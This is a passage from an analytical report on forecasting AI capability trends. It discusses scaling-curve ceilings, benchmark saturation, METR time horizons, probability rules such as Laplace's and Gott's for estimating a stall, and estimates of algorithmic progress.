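Steady improvement would look fast while models crossed the flat stretch and slower afterwards, which could be mistaken for the bend of an S-curve. But horizons kept growing quickly beyond that stretch, from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling about every 100 days. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result is a reason not to read too much into a change of pace over a short part of the scale.

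### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Researchers can test for a ceiling more directly within a single training run, because they control the method and can watch the whole curve. Khatri and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning in October 2025, using more than 400,000 hours of AI chip time. They fitted the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solves, R, to the compute spent, C:

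R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share the model solved before this training, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In their longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours, and it predicted the next 50,000 well. The estimated ceiling was about 0.61, and repeated runs suggested an uncertainty of about 0.02 either way. The rise from 0.52 to 0.61 with higher numerical precision was therefore much too large to be noise.

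This is good evidence that a ceiling can be predicted once a run is well under way, but it is much less useful for predicting one at the start. When C is far below C_mid, the gain is close to (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B, and the data determine only that product. If B is 1, for example, doubling both the possible gain and C_mid leaves the early curve almost unchanged. The prediction also covered only a doubling of compute, while developers have been increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold from one model to the next.

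The fitted ceiling of 0.61 applies to one model, one recipe and one set of problems, and is not a limit on reinforcement learning in general. When Khatri and colleagues applied their recipe to a larger model, its performance levelled off higher, and it beat the smaller model's results with about a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

### Fixed and moving ceilings

The same question applies to pre-training compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected the scores of about 5,000 existing models on six tests and evaluated over 2,000 more themselves. For each amount of compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below, rather than the average. An S-curve in the logarithm of compute fit these estimates well.

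They then checked whether the boundaries hold over time by fitting a curve to the models from one period and counting how many models from the next period scored above it. The table gives the boundary for models pre-trained with 1e24 FLOP.

| Test | What it measures | Boundary at 1e24 FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Some |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70% | Little |
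| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56% | Little |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Keeps rising |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Little |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Little |

On four of the six tests, the share of newer models above the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. In mathematics, too many newer models beat the earliest boundary, because developers had found better ways to train models of the same size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that model size sets a stable ceiling on some tasks, but that the ceiling in mathematics moves.

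This evidence only weakly supports calling the boundary "stable". The first period ended in June 2024 and the other three lasted three months each, so each test covered only the next quarter. Two percentage points is also a lot when only 2% of models should be above the line, since the true share could be anything from zero to 4%. The check compared old and new models within the same range of compute, so it shows whether better methods raised the boundary, but not whether the curve levels off where the formula predicts at untried scales. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of recipe or architecture could shift the boundary upwards.

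The mathematics result matters more to a forecaster than the four stable ones, because a ceiling fitted to mathematics scores in mid-2024 would have predicted the following year's scores badly, even though it described that year's methods fairly.

### Breaks that leave no trace

A smooth S-curve at least slows down before it stops. A scaling law can also change direction abruptly. Ethan Caballero and colleagues, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2023), proposed a formula for curves made of several straight segments on a logarithmic chart, joined by bends. With one bend, or "break", it is:

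y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

- y is the model's error, and x is the compute, data or model size.
- a is the floor that the error approaches.
- b sets the size of the error above the floor.
- c₀ is the slope before the break, and c₀ + c₁ is the slope after it.
- d is the scale at which the break occurs.
- f sets how gradual the break is, with values near zero giving a sharp corner.

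The formula extrapolated considerably better than simpler ones on a large collection of results from vision, language and other fields. It can also describe sudden improvement, as when a model learns to add. The formula's floor, a, is different for every task, so the work gives no general ceiling for AI.

The formula also shows when a future break is predictable. Suppose the slope falls from 0.3 to 0.05 at the break, so that further scaling achieves very little. If the break is gradual (f = 1), the error above the floor is already 2.4% higher than the old trend at a tenth of the break's scale and 11% higher at half, differences that careful experiments could detect. If the break is sharp (f = 0.1), the difference is 78% at ten times the break's scale but only about 0.002% at half the break's scale, which is far below any realistic noise.

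Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need measurements close to a sharp break, or beyond it, to extrapolate past it. A developer can sometimes get these with less compute by finding a smaller system that breaks in the same way, but the developer has to know what to look for. Without such measurements, a long record of smooth scaling rules out nearby gradual breaks but not sharp ones.

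### When the test runs out before the models do

Many apparent ceilings are limits of the test rather than of the models. No score can exceed 100%, so a curve fitted to scores will level off however good the models become. Faulty questions can make it level off sooner.

Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit each year, and its chance of answering a question correctly is 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)). One test has questions of difficulty 0 and another has questions of difficulty 4.

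| Year | Ability | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 50% |

Although the model improved at the same rate throughout, progress seems to be ending on the easy test and taking off on the hard one.

METR's time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but measuring it requires tasks that models fail. In METR's January 2026 update, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the tasks can barely distinguish one strong model from another. If a few of the remaining failures came from faulty tasks that nobody could pass, the measured horizon would stop rising while the models kept improving.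 METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53 in that update, generally because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored.

A trend can also flatten because of how developers built the models. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for the uneven ratio of data to parameters in their two model families, a straight line explained 95% of the variation, up from 91%.

Putting different tests on one scale solves part of the problem. Item-response theory, a set of statistical methods also used for school exams, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In the example, results from a few models on both tests would be enough to show that the second is four units harder, and the steady yearly gain would reappear. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI benchmarks this way. According to Naam, it has risen steadily for years, while scores on individual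 benchmarks have approached their maximum one after another.

Anthropic keeps a similar index. METR spent from August to October 2026 studying the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding had changed several times during the study. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the judgement.

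A joint scale has weaknesses too. Its units come from the statistical model, so "steady" growth on it is partly a matter of definition, as Lewis's objection about thermometers implies. It also measures only the abilities that the tests cover. Naam reports that a five-point rise on Epoch's index has corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. Horizons estimated this way are 33 times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time in the company's own research, and 41 times as long as the equivalent tasks for Google's models.

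In its November update, METR tried to include some of the missing work. In one task, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at this kind of judgement than at coding. One round of results isn't enough to tell whether this is an early sign of a ceiling on tasks that are hard to check, or the low end of a curve that hasn't yet risen steeply, like the hard test's curve in its first two years.

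### An audit of the evidence

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data and ended up auditing the data instead. The audit covers a selected sample of 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 recorded events up to 12 August 2026.

To find a ceiling on how far compute can raise capability, a forecaster needs systems with both a compute estimate and a capability score. Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR horizon. The gaps depend on what companies choose to disclose, so they are not random. Forecasters therefore have the least information about the systems that matter most for detecting a recent slowdown.

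Costa also compared seven models' results on METR's old and new tasks. One doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.39. That ratio alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137, which would account for most of the drop to METR's new figure of 131. Seven models are too few to measure the ratio precisely. Costa estimates that testers would need to run about 31 models on both versions to reliably detect a 10% difference between the two scales. A forecaster who joins two versions of a benchmark without this check could mistake a change in the tasks for an acceleration or a slowdown in AI.

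The evidence is also less varied than it looks, because 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit came from METR's programme. Costa calculates that the results are as concentrated as if they came from fewer than two sources of equal size. Reanalyses of METR's data can improve the statistics, but they can't show whether another group's tasks would produce the same curve. Costa considers dated forecasts defensible if they specify the versions of the tests, how those versions are linked and where the results come from. A second long-running programme that tested the same models on different tasks would do more to show whether an apparent ceiling, or the apparent lack of one, is false than fitting another curve to the same data.

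## How can one put a probability on a limit that nobody has identified?

A forecaster can estimate how likely AI progress is to stall within a given time, even though nobody can measure the distance to an unidentified limit. The simplest methods use only the age of the trend. Others use a guess about the risk in each year, or the history of other technologies. One way to compare the methods is to use each to estimate the chance that AI goes another five years without a stall. If the trend began in 2012 with AlexNet, which set off the boom in neural networks, it is now 14 years old.

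### Laplace's urn

The rule of succession that Filan suggested applying to AI comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace. As Ord recounts in *The Lindy Effect* (2023), Laplace imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of white and black balls, putting each ball back before drawing the next. If every possible share of black balls was equally likely at the start, then after n white balls in a row the chance that the next one is black is 1/(n + 2).

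For AI, each year is a draw and a stall is a black ball. After 14 years without a stall, the chance of one in the next year is 1/16. If that year passes safely, the chance falls to 1/17, and so on. The chance of five more years is:

15/16 × 16/17 × 17/18 × 18/19 × 19/20 = 15/20 = 75%

Before the first draw, however, the rule puts the chance of a black ball at 50%. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* points out that in 2003 this would have given the Gherkin, a new London skyscraper, a 50% chance of collapsing within a year. The post recommends choosing a sensible first-year risk and replacing n + 2 with n + M + 2, where a larger M means a lower starting risk. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a similar adjustment for forecasts of human-level AI. If the chance of a stall in the first year was 5%, M is 18, and the chance of five more years without a stall is now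 33/38, or 87%. Two forecasters looking at the same record can therefore differ by 12 percentage points because they disagree about how risky the trend looked in 2012.

### Gott's argument from duration

J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, reached almost the same answer by a different argument. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so it was equally likely to come at any point in the Wall's life and had a 50% chance of coming in the middle half. If it did, the Wall would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. The Wall came down 20 years later, and Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

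In general, the chance that something lasts at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). If it has already lasted 14 years, Y is 5/14 for five more years, and the chance is 14/19, or about 74%.

Gott, in *Space Longevity*, reports a test on the 313 world leaders who were in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. With one case undecided, 94.55% had stayed in office for a time within his 95% range. But that range runs from 1/39 to 39 times the present age. For AI, this means between four months and 546 more years. That prediction is very likely to be right, but the range is too wide to be of much use to an investor.

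Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows why Gott's rule can fail once we know something's age. About half of a random collection of dogs are in the first half of their lives, as the rule implies. But if we know that a particular dog is 12, and roughly how long dogs live, we can infer that it is probably in the second half. Caves picked six dogs over ten years old and offered Gott $1,000 bets that each would die before reaching twice its age, with two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott refused, and Caves would have won all six.

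Caves argues that once we know something's age, the forecast depends entirely on what we believed beforehand about total lifespans. Gott's formula is correct only if those beliefs include no typical time scale. AI has several such time scales, including the four to five years needed for a new chip factory and the supply estimates that run to 2030. The 74% is therefore a starting point for someone who ignores everything about AI except its age.

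### Years, orders of magnitude or FLOP

Laplace's rule can give different answers for different units of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, describe a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If the whole decade counts as one draw, the chance of another decade without an earthquake is 67%. Ten yearly draws give 52%, and ever shorter draws bring the answer towards 50%. They recommend using this limiting value, which is T/(T + t) for a further time t after a time T without an earthquake, the same as Gott's formula. For AI the unit hardly matters, since Laplace's rule gives 75% with yearly draws and 74% with monthly ones.

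The estimate depends heavily on the start date chosen for the trend. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay about people who predict that AI progress will level off, dates the trend from 2019 and arrives at a 22% chance that it ends within two years. Starting from 2012 would give 12.5%.

We could also start the record 70 years ago, in 1956, when AI research got its name, but then we would have to count the field's two long slumps, the "AI winters" of the 1970s and of the years around 1990. For a record of T years with S past events, Sevilla and Erdil calculate the chance of no event in the next t years by raising T/(T + t) to the power S + 1. With two slumps in 70 years, the chance of avoiding another for five years is (70/75)³, or 81%.

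For the trend in Carlini's example, with six orders of magnitude behind it and three to go, Gott's formula gives 6/9, or 67%. This figure is lower because the start date is later, not because the unit changed. At fourfold growth a year, six orders of magnitude take ten years and three take five, and 10/15 is also 67%.

The choice between counting years and counting orders of magnitude matters when growth changes pace. Fourteen years of fourfold annual growth add up to 8.4 orders of magnitude. If compute then only doubled each year, the next five years would add 1.5, and the chance of getting through them without reaching the limit would be 85%. Orders of magnitude are the better unit if the limit lies at a particular scale, but years make more sense if it depends on something that wears out with time, such as investors' patience.

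Measuring the distance in raw FLOP gives a very different answer. Five years of fourfold annual growth multiply compute by 1,024, so the distance ahead is 1,023 times the distance already covered. Gott's formula gives a 1/1,024 chance, or about 0.1%, that growth continues that far. It would have given the same chance in 2014 and in 2019, and compute kept growing for five years both times. Those two outcomes are strong evidence against measuring the distance in raw FLOP.

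### A fixed risk each year

A forecaster can also assume that the risk of a stall is the same every year. With a yearly risk of 5%, the chance of five years without a stall is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. This calculation doesn't use the age of the trend, but the age can help the forecaster judge whether 5% is reasonable.

| Yearly risk of a stall | Chance of lasting the first 14 years | Chance of five more years | Chance of twenty more years |
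|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 95% | 82% |
| 5% | 49% | 77% | 36% |
| 10% | 23% | 59% | 12% |
| 20% | 4% | 33% | 1% |

Fourteen years without hitting a limit make a yearly risk of 20% look unlikely, but they do little to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% one. Over twenty years, the chance of hitting a limit would be about 18% at a constant yearly risk of 1% and about 64% at 5%.

If all four risks in the table were equally likely in 2012, the chance of getting through the first five years without a stall was 66%, the average of the four figures. After 14 years without a stall, the higher risks have become much less probable, and the chance of five more years has risen to 83%. Ord explains that a trend can therefore look safer with age even though its underlying risk of stalling hasn't changed. Its survival is only evidence that the risk was probably low from the start.

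Ord also shows that age can be reassuring even if the risk rises every year, provided that nobody knows how large it is and it doesn't rise too fast. How reassuring depends on how the risk changes. His results imply the following chances for a trend that is 14 years old:

| How the risk behaves | Chance of five more years |
|---|---|
| The trend's strength drifts up and down at random, and a stall comes when it gets too low | 86% |
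| The risk is constant | 74% |
| The risk rises in proportion to the trend's age | 54% |
| The risk rises in proportion to compute, fourfold a year | 0.1% |

The last row is the raw-FLOP calculation in another form. The third row is harder to dismiss, because each further increase in scale costs more and each new discovery may take more effort.

These figures cover stalls from any cause. A shortage of chips would have ended the 14-year record just as an unknown barrier would. Multiplying the 74% by a separate estimate for chips and electricity would therefore count those shortages twice. To isolate the unidentified limits, a forecaster has to divide the risk between known and unknown causes. If each accounted for half, the chance of avoiding a stall from unknown causes for five years would be the square root of 74%, or 86%.

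### How other technologies have fared

Trends in other technologies give forecasters evidence they can't get from the age of a single trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested simple trend forecasts on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. For every possible starting year, they extended each technology's trend using only the six years of data up to that point, then compared the result with actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

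Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and nothing later cancels the shock. The expected error of a forecast is then:

E²/K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

- E is the typical error in the logarithm of the cost.
- K is the typical size of one year's shock.
- m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend.
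- τ is the number of years ahead.

The first τ comes from accumulated shocks, and τ²/m comes from misjudging the slope of the trend. With six years of data, m is 5, and the typical error is about 1.5 times the size of a yearly shock for a forecast one year ahead, 4.5 times for five years and 14 times for twenty.

The actual errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors well. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

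Some of the trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. The model can also estimate the chance of a slowdown. The table gives the chance, based on 14 years of data, that average improvement over the next five years will be less than half the past rate on a logarithmic scale.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Chance of less than half the past rate |
|---|---|---|
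| Transistors | 39% | 8% |
| Hard disks | 44% | 10% |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | 20% |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 24% |
| Solar panels | 10% | 32% |

Laplace's rule, Gott's formula and a 5% yearly risk all give a 23–26% chance of a stall, within the range in the table. The two kinds of estimate measure slightly different things, though, because a poor five years need not be a lasting stall. Rapid progress also offers only limited protection, since Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster usually have larger shocks too.

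"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" probably makes trends look somewhat too reliable for estimating the chance of an unknown limit. The paper started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. That makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but someone estimating how often progress fails would want to keep any of the 13 that had once improved. Much of the chemical data also comes from a book published in 1972, so it doesn't cover the 1973 oil crisis.

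### Dennard scaling ended, and Moore's law changed its meaning

Two trends in computer chips show how much the estimate depends on which trend we count. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described what happens when engineers shrink a transistor. If they reduce its dimensions and voltage by 30%, it takes up half the area, uses half the power and switches about 40% faster. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors and run faster without getting hotter.

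Dennard scaling lasted about 30 years, until around 2005. It ended because transistors leak current even when they are off, and the leakage became too great for engineers to keep lowering the voltage. Clock speeds levelled off at a few billion cycles per second, and manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip instead. In 2000, Gott's formula would have given Dennard scaling a 72% chance of lasting until 2010. One miss doesn't discredit a 72% forecast, but engineers who understood leakage had a much better reason to doubt the trend than its age.

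It has been harder to show that Moore's law has ended. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He revised this to every two years in 1975. Other people turned it into a claim that computing speed doubles every 18 months. That version became harder to defend when clock speeds levelled off, but the number of transistors kept rising.

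In 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Moore's law was dead, while Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said it was alive and well. Both could be right, because Huang was talking about performance for a given price and Gelsinger about the number of transistors.

We could count this history as one trend that has lasted 60 years or as several shorter ones, some of which have ended. Trends in a single technique end fairly often, but engineers can switch techniques, so trends in the results customers want from a technology last longer. AI has the same ambiguity, since returns from larger pre-training runs have disappointed while time horizons have kept growing. A 75% chance of five more years is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster specifies which trend has to continue.

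Engineers don't always find another technique that someone will pay for. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of airspeed records, which rose through three or four generations of engines, from propellers to ramjets, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Forecasters can also predict a limit too soon. In another of the essay's examples, official forecasters repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but the growth continued.

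### Allowing for a mistaken model

Each of these estimates assumes that the method behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a standard formula to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the event and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

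The correction is so large because the original estimate was extreme, and extreme confidence in progress needs the same kind of correction. Suppose a model puts the chance that AI will go five more years without a stall at 99%. If there is a 20% chance that the model is wrong, and Gott's 74% applies in that case, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.74, or 94%. The chance of a stall rises from 1% to 6%. If the model's estimate had been 80%, allowing for the same 20% chance of error would have lowered it only to 79%.

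A 20% chance of error may be reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes. A forecast can also fail because its model or the underlying theory is wrong, even if every calculation is right. In AI this can happen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the ceiling implied by one S-curve in the same month that researchers published the curve.

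### Mixing a stall into a forecast

The formula can also combine a forecast that assumes no stall with one that assumes AI stalls. Suppose that without a stall, the median time to some milestone is four years, with an 80% chance that it takes between two and eight. With a stall, the median is 20 years and the 80% range is eight to 50. The table treats both forecasts as bell curves on a logarithmic scale.

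| Chance of a stall | Median time to the milestone | Time by which there is a 90% chance of reaching it | Chance of reaching it within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 years | 8 years | 95% |
| 10% | 4.3 years | 12 years | 88% |
| 25% | 5 years | 24 years | 76% |
| 50% | 8 years | 37 years | 56% |

A 25% chance of a stall delays the median date for the milestone by only one year, but it triples the time needed for 90% confidence. Two forecasters can therefore publish similar medians and disagree greatly about the risk of a long delay. The 90% date is more useful to someone who needs to know when the milestone is nearly certain.

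Only a stall that comes before the milestone can delay it, so the relevant probability depends on how far away the milestone is. If the risk of a stall is 5% a year, the chance of one occurring in time to matter is 19% for a milestone four years away and 40% for one ten years away.

### Are these numbers worth having?

A sceptic can object that these calculations mostly reflect their assumptions. For the same 14 years, reasonable assumptions give a chance of five more anywhere from 54% to 87%, and the record alone isn't enough to show which assumptions are right. When people can't agree on the right model or on the probabilities, which is sometimes called deep uncertainty, a precise figure may give false confidence.

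The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) advises planners to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than debate precise probabilities. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments could likewise prepare for several AI futures and decide in advance what evidence would change their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. Sarma and colleagues add that an official can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular policy would change that probability.

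The usual reply is that people who have to act can't avoid estimating probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this argument by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned of disaster. When doing nothing is also an option, decision-makers have to use rough and contested estimates.

Suppose a company can build a data centre for $10 billion, and will get back $14 billion if AI progress continues for five years or $2 billion if it stalls. The company breaks even on average if the chance of continued progress is 67%. If it cares only about the average return, its decision whether to build implies a judgement about whether the chance is above or below 67%. Scenario planners make similar judgements when they leave out a scenario because it seems too far-fetched.

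But a decision requires only enough precision to tell whether the probability of success is above or below the break-even point. If success would return $30 billion, the company would break even at 29%, and every estimate from 54% to 87% would favour building. If success would return $14 billion, the break-even point would be 67%, with estimates on both sides of it, and a more precise calculation from Gott's formula wouldn't settle the decision. The company would then do better to build a smaller first stage or sign contracts it can cancel, which is close to what RAND recommends.

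The company can also use a range of probabilities instead of choosing between one exact number and none. *Broad Timelines* argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad probability distribution over when advanced AI will arrive. The company could treat the chance of a stall the same way, giving some weight to each plausible estimate. It could then use the average to decide whether to build and the spread to decide how much to pay for the right to change its mind.

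## How do forecasters allow for techniques not yet invented?

A company deciding whether to build a data centre has to consider what might restart AI progress as well as what might stop it. A technique nobody has described yet may overcome an obstacle that today's methods cannot. Forecasters have one recent example from the winter of 2024, when larger models disappointed and a new kind of training restored fast progress.

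### The slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows* reported that OpenAI was developing new techniques to make up for smaller gains in its basic language models, and that Google had run into similar trouble. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) cited three people with inside knowledge of delays and disappointing results at several companies trying to beat GPT-4. Training runs took months and often suffered hardware failures, power was short, and developers had used up the easiest text to get.

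OpenAI had already released the remedy in September, two months before these reports, when it introduced o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pre-training compute OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Epoch fitted an S-curve relating pre-training compute to test scores across OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute. Across several tests and developers, the central estimate for the gain from reasoning was equivalent to around ten times as much pre-training compute, with a range from one to 100 times.

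The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute. But the tenfold figure overstates the benefit of this training, because in the Claude models that Epoch examined, about half of the gain came from letting the model write much longer answers. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale, using the kind of joint statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their scores show how abruptly the pace changed:

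| Period | Leading model at start and end | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | GPT-4 (1.60), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.81) | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| June 2024 to August 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.81), GPT-5 (2.65) | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Both periods together | GPT-4 (1.60), GPT-5 (2.65) | 1.05 | 0.43 |

A forecaster who extrapolated from the first period would have predicted only about a quarter of the progress that followed. The average pace over both periods was slightly below the long-run trend of 0.55 a year that Ho and colleagues estimate, so someone who trusted that trend in mid-2024 would have come fairly close without having heard of reasoning models. This isn't a fair test, though, because Ho and colleagues fitted the trend in late 2025, when the data already included the recovery.

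Researchers inside the companies were less surprised than outsiders. OpenAI had worked on o1 under the code names Q* and Strawberry. Noam Brown, one of its developers, told a conference in October 2024 that 20 seconds of thinking had helped a poker program as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Patel reported in his late 2023 essay *Will scaling work* that almost all the researchers he talked to at the big companies were "quite confident they'll get self-play to work". He used "self-play" to mean a model judging its own attempts and learning from the better ones. When he asked why they were so sure, they cited confidentiality.

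Reasoning models came from a known research direction, but the researchers who were confident in it gave no date, probability or estimate of the gain. An outsider could not distinguish their confidence from that of researchers whose ideas later failed.

### A trend that already contains inventions

Most quantitative forecasts assume that the training compute needed for a given result will keep falling at its past rate. This means assuming that new ideas will keep arriving about as often as before, without predicting individual inventions. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three to six each year, and they use the lower figure in their estimate of effective compute.

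Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) compares two ways forecasters estimate these rates. The first is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it over the years and measure how fast the compute they used fell. Few models qualify, so the results are erratic. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute, and a fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million-fold in a year. The second is to fit a statistical model to the compute, release date and capability of many systems at once. This usually means assuming that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that without this assumption the growth rate could be as much as nine times lower.

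Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives the most common figure, a threefold gain each year. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

| Estimate | Training stage covered | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pre-training | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3 | 2–40 |
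| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 2–50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 20 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | All training | 10 | 2–50 |

Over five years, a threefold annual gain multiplies efficiency by 243, a sixfold gain by about 7,800 and a tenfold gain by 100,000. The choice between these central estimates is therefore enough to determine many forecasts, even without considering the ranges around them.

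The catch-up progress in MIRI's title is the fall in the cost of matching something AI could already do. Part of that fall comes from distillation, where developers train a cheaper model on the output of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the compute. Distillation helps latecomers a great deal but does little for a developer at the frontier who has run into an obstacle, because there is no stronger model to copy. Forecasters should therefore give catch-up rates less weight when judging whether inventions will get AI past a limit.

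The agreement around threefold is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the figures are for different quantities and could easily have differed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources for a rate of three or four times a year: Epoch's estimate for training compute, a guess by Amodei, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which measures the cost of running open models after subtracting the fall in hardware prices.

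### Many small steps or a few large ones

A smooth trend is a better guide to future inventions if it consists of many small ones, because a few missing ideas then make little difference. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains largely to incremental changes that add up, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Amodei, quoted in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, describes a mixture in which companies often find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes two times and occasionally ten times. On that description, one tenfold gain equals almost 13 of the 1.2-times gains multiplied together.

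*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found the gains even more concentrated. The researchers took a small modern transformer, reversed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. But the advantage of transformers over the older LSTM networks grew with scale, from about sixfold at 1e15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3e16. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute gave a 3,360-fold improvement in efficiency since 2012. The step from LSTMs to early transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data for another 3.7. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

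If this is right, measured efficiency could rise every year even if researchers invented very little, because developers kept moving to scales at which old inventions helped more. The paper describes a hypothetical series of ever larger transformers, all built to the same modern design. Their efficiency improves by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against a plain transformer. Forecasters could therefore infer almost nothing from a smooth trend of this kind about how often useful ideas arrive.

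The weak point is the extrapolation from LSTM experiments below 1e17 FLOP to training runs at least 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which inventions that help only at larger scale can't explain. Better data is a more plausible explanation for that year's improvement.

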